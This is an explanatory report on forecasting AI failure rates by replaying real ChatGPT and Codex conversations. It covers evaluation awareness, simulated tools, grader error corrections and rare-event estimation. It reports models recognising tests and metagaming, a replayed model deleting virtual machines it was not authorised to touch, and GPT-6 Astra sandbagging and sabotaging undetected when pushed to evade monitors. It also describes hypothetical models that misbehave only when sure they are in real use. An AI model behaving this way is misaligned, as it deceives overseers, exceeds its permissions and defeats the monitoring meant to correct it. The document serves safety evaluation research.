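The safety and alignment chapters of the September 2026 GPT-6 Astra card contain no forecast for ChatGPT conversations and do not check the forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two smaller models, lists hard prompts and tests for users under 18 in its section on safe replies, but no replay forecast.

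OpenAI did continue to replay its own employees' work with Codex, its coding agent. In these runs, another model simulates the tools so the candidate model can't damage real systems. A monitor rates each run's behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks with each of two models, and the monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's at level 3 or above. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. A similar comparison on 50,319 tasks gave 42 flags for GPT-6 Sol and 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

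These comparisons show which model the monitor flags more often on the same tasks, but they don't predict how often it would flag either model in public use. OpenAI warns that its employees use the agent for different work than customers do. Astra's chain of thought also mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which could have made Astra look better than it would be in real use. Excluding runs where either model mentioned a test did not shrink the gap in flag rates, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

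The closest thing to a check after deployment is also in the GPT-5.6 card. The Codex replay indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and when OpenAI monitored its employees' real use of the model, it saw increases "of similar magnitude". The card doesn't give the figures in its text. Some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was easier than one made entirely from an older model's records.

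All of this evidence comes from OpenAI's staff, using OpenAI's conversations, graders and software. Outsiders can't repeat the main study because the conversations and most of the models' chain of thought are private. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to test how well public conversations predict their models' behaviour. Only Anthropic and Google have the records to find out whether replaying private conversations would forecast failures equally well for Claude and Gemini.

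## How closely a replay matches real use

A model may behave differently in a replay than with a live user if it recognises the replay as a test, or if its tools no longer respond as they did in the original conversation. OpenAI has looked for signs of recognition in ChatGPT conversations and has tested simulated tools on its employees' coding work.

### Three measures of evaluation awareness

The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. Williams and colleagues gave finished conversations to a copy of GPT-5.2 that had no memory of writing the replies, and asked it to classify each one as real traffic or an evaluation. This copy, the detector, shows what the model can work out when asked, but in ordinary use the model may never consider the question.

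Another measure is stated awareness. A monitor model with fixed instructions reads the tested model's chain of thought and flags passages where the tested model reasons that someone is testing its alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends). OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) gives an example from the company's o3 model: "This looks like a test of alignment".

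A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes, simple classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally, could separate test prompts from real ones when trained on the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes also classed existing tests for deception as test-like. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises other experiments in which researchers strengthened or suppressed internal signals of this kind and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Counting mentions of testing in the chain of thought therefore gives only a lower bound on recognition that may affect the results.

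The third measure, metagaming, is broader. OpenAI uses this term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task, such as who will grade the answer or whether a monitor will notice a shortcut. If a model decides not to invent Sunday hours for Daniel's pharmacy because someone may compare its reply with the web page, it is metagaming, even if it believes Daniel is a real user. This is worrying even though the answer is correct, because the model might answer differently if it thought nobody would check.

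### Results for GPT-5.2

Williams and colleagues applied all three measures to GPT-5.2's real conversations, to a replay of those conversations, and to six groups of conventional tests. The tests covered scheming (covertly working against the developer), cheating on tasks, programming, mathematics and difficult questions from OpenAI's own research. The 5.1% figure for replayed conversations comes from OpenAI's public summary.

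| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's verdict of "evaluation" | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Stated awareness | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The detector recognised nearly every conventional test, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions or an instruction to write a file named "solution.py". The real traffic it mistook for tests often came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments, which resemble exam questions.

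The match is looser for stated awareness, which is rare. A rate of 0.018% is 18 in 100,000, so a replay within a factor of 2.6 could have a rate from about 7 to 47 in 100,000. Even the top of that range is far below the lowest rate in the alignment tests, 1,200 in 100,000.

A replay in which the model mentions being tested less often is not always more realistic. In an online discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, a reader asked what prompts a model to mention being tested. Someone replied that, in both real and replayed conversations, it happens when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since the model last read it, and that this is why replays without simulated tools show less awareness than real use. If so, these replays leave out some of the unexpected events that occur in the live service, and those events may cause other failures too.

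The GPT-5.2 comparison was also easier than a real forecast because the model was continuing its own conversations, not an older model's. The GPT-5.4 study tested the harder case, and its 20 failure categories included stated awareness of any kind of evaluation. Replaying GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4 gave a forecast of 2.7 per 100,000 for this category, and the live rate was 2.2. GPT-5.2's live rate had been 10.3, so the replay correctly predicted a large fall. But with roughly 200,000 conversations replayed, the forecast is based on only about five replies.

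### Independent studies of evaluation awareness

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models distinguish tests from real use, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored nine models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents' work.

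Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer material, 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's other models. A later model might therefore recognise a replay that GPT-5.2 could not distinguish from real traffic, so a developer has to repeat the measurement for each candidate.

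The wording of the question also affects how often a model judges a transcript to be an evaluation. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 different questions about the same transcripts, which came from two sets of work-like tasks. It answered "evaluation" for 0% to 5% of them when asked about the motive behind the interaction, and for more than 89% when asked where the interaction came from. Williams and colleagues' figures of 5.4% and 5.1% are comparable because the same detector produced both. But neither is a fixed property of GPT-5.2, and a different question might have revealed a difference between real and replayed conversations.

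Li and colleagues had six models each judge conversations that the others had written with real users. All six judges found Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most like real use. The researchers then removed up to nine messages from the end of each conversation and had the judging model rewrite them. Which model wrote the original conversation still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation in the verdicts, and this share did not decline steadily as the judge rewrote more messages.

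A replay replaces only the last reply, so the earlier replies keep the old model's style. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the judge's own model family, as OpenAI does when it uses GPT-5.4 to replay GPT-5.2's conversations. An evaluator who uses a Claude model to replay ChatGPT conversations can be less sure that they will look equally natural.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried to build realistic tests without replaying conversations. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, started from logs of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A model summarised the real tasks, and a simulator, playing both the user and the tools, gave the same tasks to the model under test. When the tested models had to pick the simulated run from a pair, most did worse than chance,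 and the best was right 62% of the time.

The models did much better when the researchers replaced the everyday tasks with opportunities to sabotage AI safety research. They often gave the high stakes as their reason for suspecting a test. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish between awareness caused by an unrealistic environment, such as implausible tool results, and awareness caused by the task itself.

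Replay largely avoids tasks that make a model suspect it is being tested, because the tasks come from real users. If one still looks like a test, it will also look like one to the released model, so the forecast should include the effect on its behaviour. Old conversations contain few high-stakes situations, however, so developers still have to construct those, and models may recognise them as tests. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore treats resemblance to real use as one of several remedies. Others include keeping information about evaluations out of training and directly suppressing models' awareness of being tested.

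### Certainty about real use

The essay *Deployment Awareness* explains how a replay can miss harmful behaviour even when average rates are similar to those in real use. A model with harmful aims could behave well by default and misbehave only when certain that it was in real use. It would pass every test without recognising any of them as a test. To misbehave, it would need only an occasional live conversation with some proof of being real that no test contains.

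The detector's verdicts cannot rule this out. It classified about 95% of GPT-5.2's real conversations as real, but a yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish "probably real" from "certainly real". If one real conversation in 1,000 contained unmistakable proof that it was real, it would be counted among the 95%.

Replay answers part of the objection because its prefixes come from real conversations. If Daniel's hurried wording and his daughter's inhaler would convince the candidate model in real use that he is a real person, they will also convince it in the replay. The grader can then find any misbehaviour that follows. A written test offers this chance only if its author invents an equally convincing user.

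A replay still leaves out evidence that could make a model certain it is in real use, so the model may never be as certain in the replay. A live search can return this morning's news, while a replayed search may return a page from March. The replay also lacks the names and addresses that de-identification removed, any attached files, and whatever the user would have written next.

A developer could measure part of this gap by having the detector give a probability instead of a verdict and comparing the most confident cases. If many live conversations received a higher probability of being real than any replayed one, the objection would apply. OpenAI's published figures do not include this comparison. The comparison would also depend on honest answers, since a model could hide its ability by misreporting the probabilities. Li and colleagues note that nobody has tested for this in this kind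 of work.

OpenAI's staff reviewed flagged samples by hand and confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of employees' conversations with Codex. None of the confirmed samples showed awareness of the deployment environment. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in the four models they tested, but acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident of escaping detection. These results suggest that such behaviour is not common today, though a model that kept such reasoning out of its chain of thought would have produced the same results.

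*Deployment Awareness* also considers a model that cannot tell tests from real use and misbehaves at random in one conversation in 10,000. A test with 1,000 scenarios would miss this about 90% of the time, and a service with millions of conversations a day would have hundreds of failures daily. A larger test, such as a replay of 200,000 conversations, would produce 20 failures on average, and the chance of none is about two in a billion. A replay of that size could still miss a much rarer failure.

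### Why agents need simulated tools

An agent's work depends on far more outside material than the one web page in Daniel's prefix. Suppose an employee asks a coding agent in March to find out why a payment program rejects some cards. The agent reads files, runs the program's tests, searches a database of failed payments and downloads a software package. By May, a colleague has fixed the fault, the database no longer holds the old payments and the package has a new version. A candidate model given the same task then may find nothing to repair, and testers would learn little about how it handles a difficult fault.

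Nor can the developer safely let the candidate work on today's live systems, where it might publish confidential code or delete payment records.

Williams and colleagues therefore use another model, the tool simulator, to write the response to each tool call. They tested it on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' work with Codex, randomly sampled from those for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.4 had generated the original trajectories. In the test, GPT-5.5 redid the final turn of each, which can involve many tool calls, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tool responses.

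Employees often use a model before the public does, so internal use needs its own forecast. OpenAI has since introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models.

### The simulator's four aids

A model given only the text of a tool call has to invent the result. It may produce a plausible file listing that omits a file the agent opened ten minutes earlier. Williams and colleagues used four aids to reduce this guesswork.

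The simulator receives the original trajectory. It can return the recorded result when the candidate model repeats a command from the old run, and adapt that result when the command is similar. This also preserves accidents such as a brief service outage, which matters because unexpected tool failures often provoke misbehaviour. The record becomes less useful as the candidate departs from the old model's approach.

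It also has **the code as it stood at the time**. OpenAI restores the right commit, which is a saved version of the code, along with any files the employee had not yet committed. The restored code sits in a container, an isolated environment where programs can run without affecting other systems. When a command needs no network or other outside resource, the simulator can run it there and return the actual output. In the payment example, the candidate would see the program fail just as it did in March.

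**A database of past tool calls and their results**, taken from other conversations, helps when there is no tool available to run. It gives the simulator examples of what a company's messaging system or error tracker normally returns, including the format and the usual amount of detail.

Finally, **read-only connections** let the simulator look things up in network services without changing them. They are safer than live access, but they show the service as it is now. If someone has since deleted the March payments, the simulator still has to invent them or rely on the old trajectory.

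Any action that would change an outside service remains simulated. If the candidate sends a colleague a message and later checks for an answer, the simulator has to keep track of the message and write a believable reply. The simulator has more opportunities to contradict itself in long runs.

Other companies use simpler versions. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests customer-service agents before release using the tool definitions from its live service. Tools that depend on stored customer data return invented responses in the correct format. A batch of 100 runs takes under ten minutes. The tests caught failed tool calls and a server set up without the software that interprets tool calls. Most of the engineering work went into integration, and the tool definitions, examples and login arrangements needed continual updating to match the live service.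 Nubank uses the simulation to screen changes but still relies on live results to decide what to deploy.

### What the discriminator test proves

To measure the simulator's realism, Williams and colleagues used a discriminator, a model based on GPT-5.4 that tries to tell real runs from simulated ones. It received the shared beginning of a trajectory and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid that the researchers tested separately made the simulated endings harder to detect, and combining the aids made them harder still.

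The large improvement shows that the aids removed the faults by which this discriminator had recognised nearly nine in ten simulated runs. Parity with one discriminator is weaker evidence that no recognisable faults remain. The simulator and the discriminator were both built on GPT-5.4, so they may overlook the same mistakes. The researchers also refined the instructions for both over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the discriminator better at detecting simulated runs. This made the test harder, but it also fitted the simulator to this particular discriminator, so a different model or an experienced programmer might still notice faults.

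The two endings differed in that GPT-5.4 wrote the real one and GPT-5.5 wrote the simulated one. The discriminator either did not detect the change of model or could not identify which model was used in the real run. Its failure to pick the real ending therefore doesn't mean that the endings were alike.

An average near 50% can also hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose the discriminator spotted every simulated run that used a network service, but preferred the simulated version of every purely local task because its output looked tidier. If the two kinds of task were equally common, the simulated runs would win exactly half the time, even though the discriminator could tell every pair apart. Separate results for each kind of task would reveal this.

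The discriminator also reads a finished record, whereas an agent can test its environment while it works. A suspicious agent might write to a database and read the entry back, or compare the clocks of two services. A simulator whose records convince the discriminator could still fail such a check.

For forecasting, it matters more whether the simulated setting produces the same failures as the real one. Williams and colleagues tested this by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own coding trajectories and comparing the failure rates with those in employees' real use. OpenAI describes the rates as "just about" within the error bars. That is encouraging, though the rates could still differ considerably if the error bars are wide. In the same setting, GPT-5.5 had higher rates than GPT-5.4 in most categories, so the simulation could at least distinguish the two models.

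Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, remains a problem in later work, and OpenAI lists it among the limitations of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. When a model's output in a coding replay mentions being tested, the cause may be something unrealistic in the simulation, or such mentions may be just as common in real coding work, where tools also fail and files change unexpectedly. A developer would have to count these mentions in live runs as well to distinguish the two explanations.

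## Finding and counting failures in the replies

Even after a realistic replay, a developer with 200,000 new replies still has to find out which kinds of failure they contain and how often each occurs. Models do most of this reading because it would take one person years, and the models' mistakes carry over into the forecast.

### Searching for failures nobody has listed

The audit looks for failures that no existing grader covers. In the procedure that Williams and colleagues registered for GPT-5.4, software proposes new types of failure, and reviewers use a written rubric to decide whether each one is new or fits an existing category. Staff then run a grader for each approved type over the whole sample to count the failures.

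The rubric affects whether a failure is recognized as new. Reviewers could have classified calculator hacking as "lying about tools", which covers invented tool results. To OpenAI, it would then have looked like an old failure becoming more common instead of a new one with its own cause.

The researchers also registered a detection limit. They predicted that no unlisted kind of misbehaviour would occur in live GPT-5.4 conversations at a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 (about 0.003%) or more. They assumed that the audit would find any type that appeared at least ten times in their sample of about 700,000 replies. Ten in 700,000 is only 1.4 per 100,000, but a failure with exactly that true rate would appear fewer than ten times in almost half of all such samples. At 2.86 per 100,000, the expected number is 20, and the chance of seeing fewer than ten is

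*e*⁻²⁰ × (sum of 20*ᵏ* / *k*! for *k* from 0 to 9) ≈ 0.005

They chose 0.5% because they allowed for up to ten unlisted types and wanted at most a 5% chance that any of them would appear fewer than ten times.

This limit applies to the check after release. The replay before release used only about 200,000 prefixes, so the same rule gives a limit of about 10 per 100,000. Five of the 20 failures that OpenAI already tracked, including extremist content and replies that encourage delusions, had live rates below this second limit in GPT-5.4.

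The calculation also assumes that the audit catches every type of failure that appears ten times. If the audit instead had a 5% chance of noticing each occurrence, it would miss a failure with 20 expected occurrences about 37% of the time. The audit found no new type of failure in GPT-5.4's live conversations, which is reassuring only if it would have noticed one. The main evidence that it would is a retrospective test on a replay of GPT-5.1, in which the audit detected calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it comes from a single, fairly common behaviour. A developer could learn more by planting several kinds of invented failures among the replies and counting how many the audit finds.

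### How grader errors distort a rare failure rate

A grader that judges almost every reply correctly can still give a badly wrong failure rate. Suppose 10 in 100,000 replies contain a failure, and the grader catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) but wrongly flags 20 in every 100,000 acceptable replies.

| | Replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With the failure | 10 | 9 |
| Acceptable | 99,990 | 20 |
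| Total | 100,000 | 29 |

The grader flags 29 replies per 100,000 as failures, almost three times the true rate, although it judges 99.98% of acceptable replies correctly. Acceptable replies are 10,000 times as common as failures, so the 0.02% that it misjudges outnumber the real failures.

If the developer knows both error rates, simple algebra removes the distortion. Let *p* be the true failure rate, *s* the sensitivity, *f* the false-alarm rate and *q* the share of replies flagged. Flags come from real failures and from false alarms:

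*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Collecting the terms with *p* gives *q* − *f* = *p*(*s* − *f*), and so

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Here it gives (0.00029 − 0.0002) / (0.9 − 0.0002), which is about 0.0001, or 10 per 100,000.

However, the correction subtracts one small number from another, so a slight mistake in the false-alarm rate can ruin it. In the next table the true failure rate is always 10 per 100,000, and the developer always assumes 20 false alarms per 100,000:

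| Actual false alarms per 100,000 | Rate the grader reports | Rate after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | −1.1 |
| 15 | 24 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 29 | 10.0 |
| 25 | 34 | 15.6 |

A grader that raises 20 false alarms per 100,000 acceptable replies correctly passes 99.98% of them, and one that raises 25 passes 99.975%. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within 5 per 100,000 from a random sample, people would have to read about 300,000 acceptable replies. Errors in the assumed sensitivity matter less. A developer who assumed 80% instead of 90% would get a corrected rate of about 11.

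Checking the flags themselves takes far less work. With 200,000 replies, this grader would flag about 58, and a person could read them in a day and find that 18 are real failures and the rest are false alarms. The two failures that the grader missed are much harder to find, because they are among the 199,942 unflagged replies.

False alarms also make changes between models look smaller. If the true rate doubled from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the grader's figure would rise by less than a third, from 29 to 38. The check after release doesn't reveal the false alarms, because it uses the same frozen grader. A forecast of 29 followed by a live rate of 29 would look perfect, even though the true rate was 10 both times. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their rates as the output of fixed measuring procedures that they have validated but that may be imperfect. Even a frozen grader can make different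 errors when the replies look different. OpenAI suspected this had happened when de-identified text seemed to cause false alarms for fabricated facts.

### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a grader without separate estimates of its error rates. The grader labels every reply, and people label a small random sample of the same replies. The estimate is

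average grader label on all replies + average of (human label − grader label) on the replies people read

The second term measures the grader's bias and removes it. If the human labels are correct, the estimate is correct on average, no matter how bad the grader is. A good grader makes the estimate more precise because its labels rarely differ from the human ones.

Combining a grader's labels with human labels works well for common failures. Suppose 10% of replies are needlessly long, and a grader catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If people label 5,000 replies, the standard error from their labels alone is about 0.42 percentage points. Adding the grader's labels on 200,000 replies reduces it to about 0.25. Without the grader, people would have to read about three times as many replies to match that.

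For rare failures the simple version can do harm. In the earlier example, human and machine labels differ on 21 replies in 100,000 (20 false alarms and one missed failure), while only 10 in 100,000 contain a failure at all. The correction is therefore noisier than the human labels by themselves. A later version of the method gives the grader's labels less weight when they are unreliable, which helps a little. Choosing the replies for people to read helps much more:

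| How the developer uses 5,000 human readings | Standard error when the true rate is 10 per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Random replies, human labels only | 14 |
| Random replies, simple prediction-powered estimate | 21 |
| Random replies, grader's labels given less weight | 12 |
| All 58 flagged replies and 4,942 random unflagged ones, weighted | 5 |

The last row applies the weights for stratified samples to the grader's flags. The error is still half as large as the failure rate. Nearly all of it comes from failures the grader missed and from random variation in which 200,000 conversations the developer drew.

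All of these figures depend on people labeling replies correctly. Experts often disagree about whether a reply encourages delusions, for example, so human labels on such subjects need checking too.

### Failures that show only in the chain of thought

A grader can label a reply as "fabricated facts", the most common of the 20 tracked failures in GPT-5.4, only if it sees the chain of thought in which the model contradicts its own claim. From the reply alone, it could find a false claim but couldn't tell whether the claim was a lie or a mistake.

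Graders don't need the chain of thought to identify forbidden content, such as hateful text. Williams and colleagues give graders the full chain of thought for deception and related behaviour, but warn that it may become less useful as evidence because future models may reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra has lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to detect misbehaviour from its reasoning (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled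 for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as describing a "substantial decrease" from previous models.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. But it takes the trend seriously and concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

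When a new model's chain of thought reveals less, the grader catches a smaller share of its lies, which lowers the forecast. Suppose the old and new models both lie in 100 of every 100,000 replies, but the grader catches 90% of the old model's lies and only 45% of the new one's. The reported rate falls from 90 to 45, so the developer reports that lying has halved. A Rogan-Gladen correction with the old sensitivity gives 50, still half the true rate. After release, the same grader again finds about 45, so the forecast looks accurate. To notice the problem, the developer has to measure the grader's sensitivity separately for each model, for example by instructing the model to deceive and counting how often the grader catches it. Even that may mislead if the model hides ordinary lies better or worse than lies it was told to tell.

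Lower monitorability matters less for detecting actions. In one replay of employees' coding work, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. The model couldn't find them and picked three others without asking, then stopped programs and removed working files on them. A monitor can detect this from the commands alone. Lower monitorability may therefore explain part of Astra's lower number of serious flags in the same kind of replay, but probably not most of it if those flags mainly concern visible actions. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider it alongside the limits of monitoring.

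Future model designs could remove more of the evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers of the network repeatedly and so can do more computation without producing text. The safety experts it interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

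### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

Better graders cannot find a failure that never appears in the replay. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure that occurs once in ten million replies would take about 30 million replies. Several research groups have tried to estimate such rates from far fewer replies.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the share of attempts in which it produces a harmful reply. They study how the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts grows as the set gets larger.

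Write *Q*(*n*) for the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. The method assumes that the most dangerous prompts follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard pattern for extreme values, after the transformation −log(−log *p*). In that case, −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. The researchers fit the pattern to the ten highest values in a small test and extend it. With invented figures in which the factor is two-thirds:

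| Prompts | Highest elicitation probability to expect | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Extrapolated |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Extrapolated |

Each of the first 1,000 prompts would be unlikely to produce a harmful reply in a single attempt, but the pattern indicates that a larger service will receive some prompts that are much more likely to produce one. The same curve gives the chance that at least one reply among *n* prompts will be harmful.

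Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some missed by far more, which raised the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the true value, which is the worse mistake for safety, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

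Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any replies, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. When the researchers instead sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. However, with 100 to 500 replies per prompt, they could measure only probabilities above about 1 in 500, which left less room for large errors.

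The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as those the released model will receive. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from past use, so a random sample of prefixes would be a natural starting point. They did not study what happens when users change their behaviour, which attackers are especially likely to do. Fitting the curve to ten values also makes the forecast sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, but a day's traffic of a billion prompts is a million times as many as a test of 1,000.

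### Making one prompt's failures more common

Measuring a prompt's elicitation probability requires sampling many replies when the probability is low. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that many harmful requests draw harmful replies, but only rarely. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave its single most predictable answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

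To avoid generating so many replies, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model by activation steering. They compare the numbers inside the network when it processes safe and unsafe examples, and add the difference while the copy is writing. They then sample from the unsafe copy and weight each harmful reply by

probability that the original model writes it / probability that the unsafe copy writes it

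Suppose the original gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe copy once in ten. About 50 of 500 replies from the copy will be harmful. If each of those is 1,000 times more likely to come from the copy than from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a failure, a weighting method called importance sampling. The total is 0.05 failures in 500 replies, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original's rate. Sampling 500 replies from the original itself would usually produce no harmful replies.

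The copy has to produce the same kinds of harmful reply as the original. If half of the original's failures were politely worded and the copy's were almost always crude, 500 samples from the copy would probably contain no polite failures, and the estimate would be half the true value. To reduce this risk, Angell and colleagues keep the copy close to the original, for example by blending the two models' probabilities or letting the original finish each reply.

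In tests on five small open models, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Those reference estimates are unreliable for rare failures, since a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears only about once in 10,000 replies, and the comparison left out prompts where no failures appeared. Some of the method's estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too rare to confirm by ordinary sampling. The results apply only to single questions and to models that don't write a chain of thought. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which developers have but most outsiders don't. Grader errors remain, because the method estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's replies, including false alarms.

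Small changes in wording sometimes changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, even though the model that rephrased the requests wasn't trying to get around the safety training. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An estimate for one recorded message is therefore a poor guide to how likely a harmful reply is when another user asks for the same thing in different words.

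Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, object that steering requires examples of the failure, which may be unavailable for very rare failures. They instead adjust the model's weights, guided by a score that rises as a reply gets closer to the event. They checked their estimates against independent reference values for events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates were on average within a factor of about 16 of the reference values. Many of the events tested were simple, such as certain words appearing, so it is unclear how well the method would work for deception or sabotage.

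Pernice and Aranguri also use an unsafe copy, but their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, blends its logits (the scores a model gives to every possible next token) with those of the original. A setting α controls the blend, from 0 for the unsafe copy to 1 for the original. They measure how often the blended model complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is still common, plot the logarithm of that rate against α, and extend a straight line through the points to α = 1. If the model complies 10% of the time at α = 0.7 and 1% at α = 0.8, the predicted rate for the original is 0.01%.

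The method assumes that the line stays straight, which Pernice and Aranguri observed but did not derive from theory. With 100 replies at each setting, they can rarely measure rates far below 1%. Estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore means extending the line across another factor of 1,000, and a slight bend could make the estimate wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Their test used one small model, Qwen 3 4B, and harmful requests that it had refused 100 times in a row. The method had to separate requests that the model would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would refuse every time. It matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies. The score measures only how well the method ranks requests, not how close its estimated rates are to the true ones. Logit Path Extrapolation also beat a basic version of importance sampling, which drew replies directly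 from the unsafe copy without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues use to keep the copy close to the original.

Evaluators without access to the weights have fewer options. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model writes an extremely long or repetitive reply, using as few as 200 queries. The method generates prompts at random, keeps those with the longest replies, varies them, and repeats. If one prompt in ten passes each of four rounds, a random prompt has an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a reply that reaches the final round's cutoff length. The method only works for failures that come in degrees, so it would not work for password theft, which has no intermediate stage to select for. The prompts are also artificial, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities do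 not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

A developer who wants to use these results to forecast failures in a live service also needs to know how often users send the prompts being tested. If one message in 100,000 is a certain kind of harmful request and the model complies once in 10,000 attempts, the failure occurs once in a billion messages. Deployment data can supply the frequency of the request, and importance sampling can supply the rate of compliance. Angell and colleagues leave estimating failure rates over ordinary users' prompts to future work. Williams and colleagues likewise propose oversampling risky prefixes and correcting for the oversampling, but note that this would still miss failures that arise only when a model gains new abilities or tools that no old conversation calls for.

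## Whose conversations are in the sample, and when they were held

A failure rate applies only to conversations like those in the sample. Even with perfect graders, a forecast for a whole service will be wrong if the sample leaves out users who run into different failures, or if people have changed what they ask since the sample was collected.

### What OpenAI's filters removed

Williams and colleagues used only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Some of their filters protect users' privacy, and others limit the study to one product. Conversations with attached files dropped out because the researchers' software couldn't yet process them. The last two columns of this table are inferences from what people use each product for:

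| Left out | Probably more common there | Failures the sample could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Users who opted out of model improvement | Confidential work and private matters | Hard to say, since little is known about these users |
| Temporary Chats | Health, sex, crime and other subjects people don't want stored | Forbidden content, bad advice in a crisis |
| Conversations with attached files | Contracts, spreadsheets, photos | Claims that the file doesn't support, obedience to instructions hidden in a file |
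| ChatGPT Enterprise | Company documents | Invented figures in a report, disclosure of confidential material |
| API traffic (other companies' software calling the model) | Custom system prompts, replies that nobody reads | Ignored instructions, errors passed on to other software |
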